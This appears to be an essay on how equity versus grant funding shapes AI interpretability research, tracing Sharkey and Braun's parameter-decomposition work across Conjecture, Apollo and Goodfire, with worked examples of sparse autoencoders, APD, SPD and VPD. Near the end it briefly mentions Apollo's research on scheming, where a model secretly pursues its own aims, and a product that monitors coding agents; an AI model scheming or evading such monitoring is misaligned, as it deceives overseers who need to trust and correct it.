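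Tom McGrath, the chief scientist, is the best-documented case. According to the announcement, he believed that doing his life's work meant "going all in on Goodfire". MATS's profile *Thomas McGrath* dates his departure from DeepMind to late 2023, a few months earlier than Contrary Research does. On either date, he left before Goodfire existed, so he can't have left because it offered him shares. He then joined South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to work on, and met Eric Ho and Dan Balsam after writing a document that matched many of their views. As a co-founder, he would have received a far larger stake than an employee. But he also had a strong scientific reason to start the company, because at DeepMind he had already worked on interpretability and the science of training data, the two subjects that intentional design combines.

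Nick Cammarata had also left his frontier lab, OpenAI, before joining Goodfire. When Deng announced the seed round in August 2024, she quoted him as saying he thought Goodfire's team was the best one to close the gap between interpretability research and its practical use. By May 2025 he was an author of Goodfire's work on editing images. Lee Sharkey worked at Conjecture and then Apollo Research before joining Goodfire.

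The professors on leave took less risk than it might seem. They can try for a large gain and still return to secure jobs at their universities if the company fails.

Departures from Goodfire are harder to trace than arrivals, because the company has good reason to publicise only its arrivals. At Safe Superintelligence, Daniel Gross left for Meta despite holding a founder's stake.

### Freedom, computing and colleagues

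Researchers had other reasons to choose Goodfire. It advertised three kinds of work for research scientists: basic research on how models process information, risky projects that might lead to a breakthrough, and tools for customers. The company said it would place each new researcher according to background and interests. Cammarata's long investigation of a retrained image model suggests that at least some staff have real freedom. Anthropic's advertisement describes a single team working on a few large projects instead of "smaller and more specific puzzles".

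Anthropic has more computing power than Goodfire and better access to models. Its interpretability researchers can examine Claude itself, while Goodfire's have worked mainly on models that others released or that partners supplied. The on-site work at OpenAI may narrow this gap for some Goodfire researchers. For people starting out, Goodfire runs a fixed-term fellowship that pays for computing, provides a mentor from the technical staff and sometimes leads to co-authorship of a paper, but doesn't guarantee a permanent job. These benefits are very valuable to someone without a laboratory, even if they never receive equity.

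Working conditions also matter. By July 2026 Goodfire wanted its head of training in the office five days a week, with one remote week a month, while Anthropic, in a January advertisement, asked most staff to come in at least a quarter of the time. A researcher with a family in another city might reasonably care more about this than about a small chance of becoming rich.

### Conjecture's hires in 2022

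Conjecture built its team without a valuation close to Goodfire's. It hired mostly from EleutherAI and the effective altruism community, where many researchers had no steady income from their work. It offered them a high salary, colleagues they already knew and a chance to work on alignment full time.

Shares would have added little to this. At a valuation of roughly $30 million, 0.2% of Conjecture was worth $60,000. For that stake to gain $7.5 million, as in the Goodfire example, Conjecture's valuation would have had to grow more than 120-fold, to about $3.8 billion. Early employees often receive larger stakes, but even 1% would have been worth only $300,000 on paper, about a year and a half of pay at $200,000 a year.

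Many of the interpretability researchers left after the company changed direction in 2023, despite any shares they had. That is understandable if they doubted the new plan and the company was struggling to raise money. Equity is best at retaining employees when they expect it to become valuable, so it is least effective when a company is in trouble.

### Whether equity moved anyone

No public evidence shows that equity, rather than the work, salary or colleagues, persuaded any of these researchers to move. BlueDot Impact's essay on safety start-ups calls equity "extremely useful for attracting top technical talent" and adds that many talented people find a growing company more gratifying than writing research reports. The essay includes no hiring data. People who joined for the money would be unlikely to say so in a company announcement.

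Elicit comes closest to a natural experiment on whether equity attracts staff. Most of the staff of Ought, a charity that could not give them shares, moved to Elicit, a company that could. But the product, the chief executive and most of their colleagues moved too, so even people who didn't care about shares had good reason to move.

Better evidence would come from offering candidates the same job with different mixes of salary and shares, or from counting how many people resign soon after their options vest. None of these companies appears to have published such figures. The advertised salaries show that Goodfire was paying enough, even without equity, to be a realistic alternative for many frontier lab researchers. Venture money funded those salaries, and may have helped recruitment more that way than by making it possible to offer shares.

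It also matters whether the recruits were new to this kind of work. Goodfire says some of its staff left nonprofits they had founded. Their new work may be more valuable, but not every hire added a researcher to the field.

### Judging your own company's product

Suppose a researcher with the options described above finds a fault in the company's main product, and reporting it would make a $5 billion sale five percentage points less likely. The report would cost the researcher, on average, 5% of $7.5 million, or $375,000, which is more than a year's salary in the middle of Goodfire's range. Most people would not consciously hide the fault, but they might ask for one more experiment before reporting it or accept a reassuring explanation too quickly. Their colleagues would have the same financial reason to agree.

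Options also reward risk more than shares do. Suppose a company can choose between a certain sale at $2 billion and a gamble with an even chance of a $4 billion sale or complete failure. Someone who owns 0.2% of the shares outright expects $4 million either way. For someone with options on the same 0.2% at a total strike price of $2.5 million, the certain sale brings $1.5 million, while the gamble brings $5.5 million half the time, or $2.75 million on average. The option holder gains more as the sale price rises, but once the options are worthless, a worse failure adds nothing to the loss. A company deciding how soon to release a powerful system faces a similar choice, except that outsiders may bear much of the damage.

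Defenders of equity can fairly answer that every employer creates incentives. A nonprofit researcher, for example, may lose their job if their results disappoint the only funder. Shareholders also have a reason to avoid scandals that would make their shares worthless. But an option holder may be risking many times the salary that a nonprofit researcher usually risks.

Goodfire reportedly refused to sell to OpenAI for more than $5 billion, a price that would have made many of its employees rich. The refusal is evidence that equity doesn't make a sale irresistible. But it shows little about what employees with options wanted, because the directors decide whether to recommend a sale.

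Staff shares can also affect who controls Anthropic. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's prospectus that its founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This may protect the company from a poor decision by the trustees, but it also lets people whose wealth depends on the share price overrule the body meant to be free of that interest.

### Critics who leave

A former employee who still owns shares loses money if public criticism damages the company, and contracts can make the pressure to stay quiet much stronger. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI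 dropped the terms after the report and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

The damage in that case came more from the contract than from the shares. A company can promise in writing that employees who leave will keep their vested equity whatever they say about its safety, and can give them years instead of 90 days to buy their shares. Critics would still lose money if the share price fell, but the company could not single them out for punishment. Small companies could easily adopt such terms before anyone has a reason to leave.

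### Staying outside the labs and giving money away

Supporters also see equity as a way to keep good researchers outside the frontier labs, which is where most businesses and governments use AI. Unvested options give people a reason to stay. In the example, a researcher who leaves after two years gives up half of a possible $7.5 million. But the most likely buyer for an interpretability company may be a frontier lab, as OpenAI's approach to Goodfire suggests. Selling to a lab would reward the researchers but also make them its employees, which the equity was meant to prevent. A stock market listing would avoid this, but few companies reach that stage.

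The argument about donations is stronger. BlueDot expects successful founders and early employees to put their gains back into safety, and Anthropic offers to match some of the equity its staff give to charity. If 20 researchers each made $7.5 million and gave away a tenth before tax, they would give $15 million, slightly more than all the contributions Ought had received by February 2024. These donors could understand the research better than most foundations do, and could fund work that no customer wants. However, grantees would need to be careful if their job was to criticise the company whose shares funded the grant.

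## One line of interpretability research under three kinds of funding

Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun worked at Conjecture in 2022, then spent about two years at Apollo Research, which relied mainly on grants at the time, before joining Goodfire in 2025. At all three, they studied how to break a neural network into parts that people can understand. Among the companies covered here, this is the closest example of the same research under different funders.

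### Features with a known answer

Sharkey and Braun wrote Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* with Beren Millidge in December 2022. They tested the method on artificial activations built from features they had chosen, because nobody knows which features a real network contains. Korznikov and colleagues later took the same approach.

They picked random directions, twice as many as the space had dimensions, and added up a few at a time in varying strengths. To imitate a real network, they made some features more common than others and some likely to appear together. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the data without giving it the directions, and scored the result:

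recovery = average, over the true features, of the best match among the learned features

The match is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two features that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If three true features have best matches of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, the score is 0.78.

This very simple autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely, which slightly surprised the team. For this to work, the penalty on active features had to be between about 0.03 and 0.3, and the autoencoder needed at least as many candidate features as there were true ones. Having up to eight times as many did little harm.

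For real networks, the team needed a test that did not require knowing the correct features. They reasoned that two autoencoders of different sizes should find the same features if both succeeded, and would be unlikely to agree if they failed. The test worked on the artificial data, but on a small six-layer language model the two autoencoders often learned quite different features. The team saw weak signs of more than 100,000 features in a model with an internal state of only 256 numbers. Sharkey later regretted publishing that figure because many readers ignored the caveats, and he suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough.

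### What others built, and why the team left

Conjecture did not release its code with the report. In June 2023, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reported that outside researchers had repeated the experiment on artificial data and were sharing their own code because the original was proprietary. By then the report's three authors had all left Conjecture.

Two groups used the method on language models that year. Sharkey supervised one, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports its results. The other was at Anthropic, which later applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. Sharkey has estimated that the Conjecture report sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. That is a good result for a preliminary report, though Anthropic was already studying superposition and would probably have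 arrived at the method anyway.

Sharkey also thought the outcome partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, rough results, which critics had attacked. But Conjecture had already turned to cognitive emulation by then, so it did not benefit. Its investors had funded an early step towards the technique behind Goodfire's first product.

The change of agenda is the most likely reason for the departures. When Apollo Research launched in May 2023, with Sharkey as a co-founder, it said it was continuing work on an existing approach to superposition and trying a new one.

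### Apollo's first two years

Apollo began under the legal umbrella of an established charity, Rethink Priorities, and had not decided whether to become a nonprofit or a company. Its founders said they would ideally rely entirely on philanthropic or public money, because selling audits or interpretability tools could give them the wrong incentives. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, and its *Apollo Research — General Support* records a further $2,178,700.

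Even with grant funding, Apollo kept its interpretability work private for the first six months because it feared that publishing would help others build more capable AI. Apollo Research (2024) later said that the lack of outside feedback had been a bigger drawback than it expected, and was unsure whether keeping the work private had been right.

The team spent about nine months trying to develop the new approach from scratch, and the results were mostly negative. They concluded that they had moved to large models before they understood small ones. In the second half of 2024 they started on another method and tested it on toy networks, which are small enough for researchers to work out what each part should do.

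### Splitting up the weights

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activity but not the weights that produce it. Sharkey listed this gap among its main problems, along with the way the penalty weakens active features. A reader of the Conjecture report worked out an example of that weakening. An autoencoder with one feature has to reproduce the number 2, and its loss for answering x is

(2 − x)² + x

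The loss is smallest at x = 1.5, so the autoencoder does best by giving an answer that is a quarter too low.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, published in January while the team was still at Apollo, split up the weights directly. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all of a network's weights as one long list, θ, and looks for parts P₁, P₂ and so on that are each as long as θ. Training makes three losses as small as possible:

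faithfulness = average squared difference between θ and P₁ + P₂ + …

minimality = difference between the network's output and the output from only the k parts that seem to matter most for this input

simplicity = sum of σᵖ over those k parts, with p between 0 and 1

Here σ stands for the singular values of a part's matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. A matrix's rank is the number of its singular values above zero. Because p is below 1, one large singular value adds less to the third loss than several small ones with the same total, so minimising it favours parts of low rank.

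A network that stores three features in two dimensions shows how the losses work together. It computes

output = max(0, WᵀWx)

where W has the columns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows spaced evenly around a circle. If only the first feature is present, x is (1, 0, 0) and Wx is (1, 0). Multiplying by Wᵀ gives (1, −0.5, −0.5), and replacing the negative numbers with zero gives (1, 0, 0), which is correct.

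The natural split has three parts, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. They add up to W, so the faithfulness loss is zero. For this input, the part with the first column gives (1, 0, 0) by itself, so the minimality loss is also zero when k is 1. Each part has rank one, the lowest possible.

Other splits do worse. Keeping W as a single part is faithful and always gives the right output, but that part has rank two. Splitting W into its two rows gives two parts of rank one, but an input with only the second feature needs both, because the top row alone returns 0.25 for that feature and the bottom row alone returns 0.75, instead of 1. Standard matrix factorisation methods would find at most two parts, because W has rank two, although the network handles three features.

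Braun and colleagues tested a similar network with five features in two dimensions, and another with 40 features in 10 dimensions. The parts they found pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 7–11% too small, a fault similar to the autoencoder's. The method also decomposed a network that computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons.

APD was impractical for anything much larger. Every part is as big as the whole network, so splitting a network of 67 million weights into 100 parts means training 6.7 billion numbers. Researchers also have to choose k, the number of parts an input needs, before they know what the parts are. And the method uses gradients to estimate which parts matter, though gradients are often a poor guide.

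### Random cuts

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) dealt with all three problems. The paper lists Goodfire addresses for all three researchers, but a footnote says that Bushnaq and Braun did most of their work while at Apollo. Grants therefore probably paid for much of what looks like Goodfire's first paper in this line of research.

The new method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into parts of rank one. Such a part is a column multiplied by a row, so in a matrix of 768 by 3,072 it takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. A small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each part on each input. Training then multiplies the part by

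m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays whole, while a part with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. The network's output has to stay the same whatever the random numbers are. A penalty on g stops the method from declaring every part essential.

In the three-feature example, an input with only the first feature should give the three columns importances of 1, 0 and 0. If the random numbers shrink the second column to 0.3 of its size and the third to 0.8, the network computes (1, −0.15, −0.4), which still becomes (1, 0, 0).

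| Toy network | APD, direction | APD, size | SPD, direction | SPD, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

A score of 1 is perfect in every column. SPD also succeeded on two kinds of network where APD had failed, one with an extra matrix in the middle and one that spread its computation over three layers. On the deeper networks, though, the results varied with the random starting point.

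SPD also overturned one of APD's findings, so even with a toy network the researchers had not been sure of the correct answer. In the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, APD had split the output matrix into about 100 parts, one for each function. SPD found a single part of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues now think this is right and blame the earlier result on a poor choice of k.

### A small language model in 2026

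In April 2026, the team moved on to a language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) breaks a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into parts. The team had found that random cuts were too weak a test, because most of the errors they cause can offset each other. Suppose a model has 100 pairs of parts, with one part in each pair adding 5 to the output and the other subtracting 5. Random cuts typically change the output by about 20, but removing only the parts that add 5 would change it by 500. The new method, VPD, therefore also searches for the most damaging cuts and trains against them.

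VPD found about 10,000 parts that the model used. On average, 205 of them mattered for any one token. Many were easy to interpret. The researchers traced how parts worked together to close brackets or choose between "his" and "her", and they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. VPD also split up attention layers, which move information between words. Earlier methods had struggled with these layers.

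The reconstruction is still rough. With only the parts that VPD marks as important, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8–12% of its training. Its output changes only moderately after 20 steps of searching for damaging cuts, but degrades severely after 160. VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders, a rival method based on activations, to reach the same accuracy, but it had no clear lead when Bushnaq and colleagues trained and tested both methods on the same objectives.

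In a forum post also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team wrote that the approach was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" to models people care about. Cost may be an obstacle. The network that predicts which parts matter has about 540 million parameters, going by its published dimensions, or eight times as many as the model it explains. In 2022 the Conjecture team likewise warned that sparse autoencoders for the largest models might cost more than training the models.

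### The move to Goodfire, and Apollo's new legal form

In its *18-month update* (December 2024), Apollo Research said there should be an organisation outside the frontier labs that improves interpretability methods and looks for their flaws. Apollo wanted to be that organisation and was looking for a large funder. Sharkey was still its chief strategy officer. In AXRP's *41* (June 2025), a podcast interview, the host introduced him as a Goodfire researcher who had recently left Apollo.

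Apollo's failure to find such a funder plausibly explains the move, but personal ties may also have played a part. Tom McGrath was one of Apollo's three official advisers in April 2024, two months before he co-founded Goodfire. Another of the main APD researchers, Stefan Heimersheim, went instead to the research organisation FAR.AI and then to Google DeepMind, according to his staff profile.

Apollo itself became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its safety research and tests was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. Fifty Years, which had led Elicit's seed round, also led Apollo's. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer, as Elicit had done with Ought.

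Apollo added a protection that Elicit did not announce. It reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, took the first of these seats. The board had only three members at the time, so the other two could outvote him.

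Sharkey, Bushnaq and Braun had left by the middle of 2025, so the new investors were not the reason the company's work on weights ended. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, along with governance work and a product that monitors coding agents.

### Comparing the three settings

| | Conjecture | Apollo | Goodfire |
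|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2022 to early 2023 | 2023 to early 2025 | Since the first half of 2025 |
| Main funding | About $10 million from investors | Grants, including $3.7 million from Open Philanthropy, and some contracts | $207 million from investors by February 2026 |
| Networks in the main papers | Artificial data and a small language model | Toy networks | Toy networks, then a larger language model |
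| Code | Proprietary | Public | Public |

Conjecture's founders had hoped to give researchers years to develop an idea, but the company announced its new direction about two months after the autoencoder report. Apollo supported the research for longer and let the team start again after a failed project, but during the second half of 2024 it had only enough money for about nine months. Apollo had explained on Manifund's *Apollo Research* page that such short-term funding makes planning harder and may rule out hiring very senior people. Goodfire had supported the work on weights for about a year when the language model results came out. It has not publicly promised how long its support will last, but it has enough money to continue for years.

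Apollo's staff had grown from 7 to 15 in about eight months, but it lost some candidates to industry because it could not match industry salaries or make firm offers quickly. Its leaders also spent so much time raising money that their research and management suffered. At Goodfire, Sharkey's team could leave fundraising to others. Four Goodfire employees worked on the 2026 paper with three people from the research training programme MATS and an independent researcher, Linda Linsefors. Philanthropy was still paying for a small part of the research, through Linsefors's grant from Coefficient Giving.

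Computing power probably mattered less at first, because toy networks need very little. It matters more now that the team wants to work on larger models, and Goodfire can afford much more of it than Apollo could.

None of the three organisations made this research depend on sales. Conjecture abandoned it before there was anything to sell, and Apollo needed to convince only its funders. Goodfire's work has no obvious customer yet, but editing a model's weights by hand would fit well with intentional design, the company's plan to control what models learn. Goodfire therefore has a commercial reason to be patient, but it may lose patience if the method fails on larger models.

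The team's progress is weak evidence that equity was the better way to fund it. By 2026 Sharkey and Braun had spent more than three years working on the problem, including a failed attempt from which they learned to start small. The field had also grown, so they had more collaborators and better methods to compare theirs with. The largest difference between Apollo and Goodfire was the amount of money, and a foundation could have supplied what this team needed. At $300,000 each, the middle of the range Goodfire advertised for research scientists, the four Goodfire employees on the 2026 paper would cost $1.2 million a year, excluding computing. Apollo had been asking philanthropists for long-term commitments of about that size.
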